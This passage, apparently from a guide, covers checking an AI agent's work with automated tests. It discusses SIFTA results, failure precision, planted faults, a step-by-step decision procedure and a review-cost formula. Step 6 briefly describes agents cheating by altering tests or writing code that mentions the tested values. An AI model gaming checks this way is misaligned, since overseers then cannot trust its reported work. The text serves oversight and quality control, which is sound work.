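| New programs | 67.3 | 69.8 | +9.6 | −0.7 |
| New batches and new programs | 66.1 | 67.8 | +9.8 | −1.1 |

SIFTA had a higher average than the hand-written instructions in all three tests, but its gains on new programs came mainly from one dataset. On the other four, the hand-written instructions did slightly better on average. The published scores are averages of only two runs. So there is fair evidence that SIFTA adapts the tests to programs it has already seen, but little evidence that the improvement carries over to new ones.

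Failure precision also doesn't measure missed faults. A constraint that fails once, on a batch that breaks the program, gets a perfect score of 1 even if it missed 20 other bad batches. The metric is therefore much more useful for reducing false alarms than false passes, which are usually the bigger problem when checking an agent's work.

The ambiguity is smaller for a whole set of checks. If every check passes but the output is flawed, the set has produced a false pass, whichever check should have caught the flaw. Planting a fault removes the remaining ambiguity, because whoever planted it knows what is wrong with the output and which check should fail. Chen and colleagues suggest planting errors automatically because SIFTA requires batches with known errors, which can be hard to obtain.

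### Deciding what to do with an output

When an output arrives, the person running the loop can accept it, send it back for repair, fix the checks, or ask someone to review it. The following procedure combines the error rates with the warning signs from earlier sections.

1. **Confirm that every check ran.** If the system skipped one, find out why before going further.
2. **If a check failed, compare its requirement with the task.** If the task really requires it, return the error message to the agent for repair.
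3. **If the task doesn't require it, fix the check.** A person should do this, not the agent whose work failed. Then run the new version on the known correct outputs and planted faults, in case loosening it lets something else through.
4. **If the task's description is unclear, ask whoever set the task.** Neither the agent nor the check's author can settle what that person wanted.
5. **If the agent reaches its retry limit, ask a person.** Raising the limit until something passes is the worst choice, because the task may be one that the agent can't solve.
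6. **If every check passed, look for signs of cheating.** These include changes to the tests and code that mentions the tested values. If the agent cheated, treat the output as a failure.
7. **If nothing looks wrong, estimate the chance that the output is correct.** Use the error rates for similar tasks, and lower the estimate for a late pass unless reviews show that late passes are equally reliable.

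What to do after the last step depends on the cost of a mistake. If p is the chance that the output is correct, L the cost of accepting a flawed output and R the cost of a review, a review is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × L > R

Suppose a wrong forecast causes the bike-hire company eight hours of extra work, and a one-hour review would find the fault. If 78% of forecasts that pass the checks are correct, accepting one without review causes an average of about 1.8 hours of extra work, so the review is worthwhile. If better checks raise that share to 93%, the average falls to about half an hour, and the company can accept the forecast without a review.

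Reviewers should also check a random sample of passing outputs. If they look only at failures, they will find false alarms and loosen the checks, but they will rarely see a false pass. The sample gives a direct estimate of p, and reviewers can add each false pass they find to the set of planted faults.
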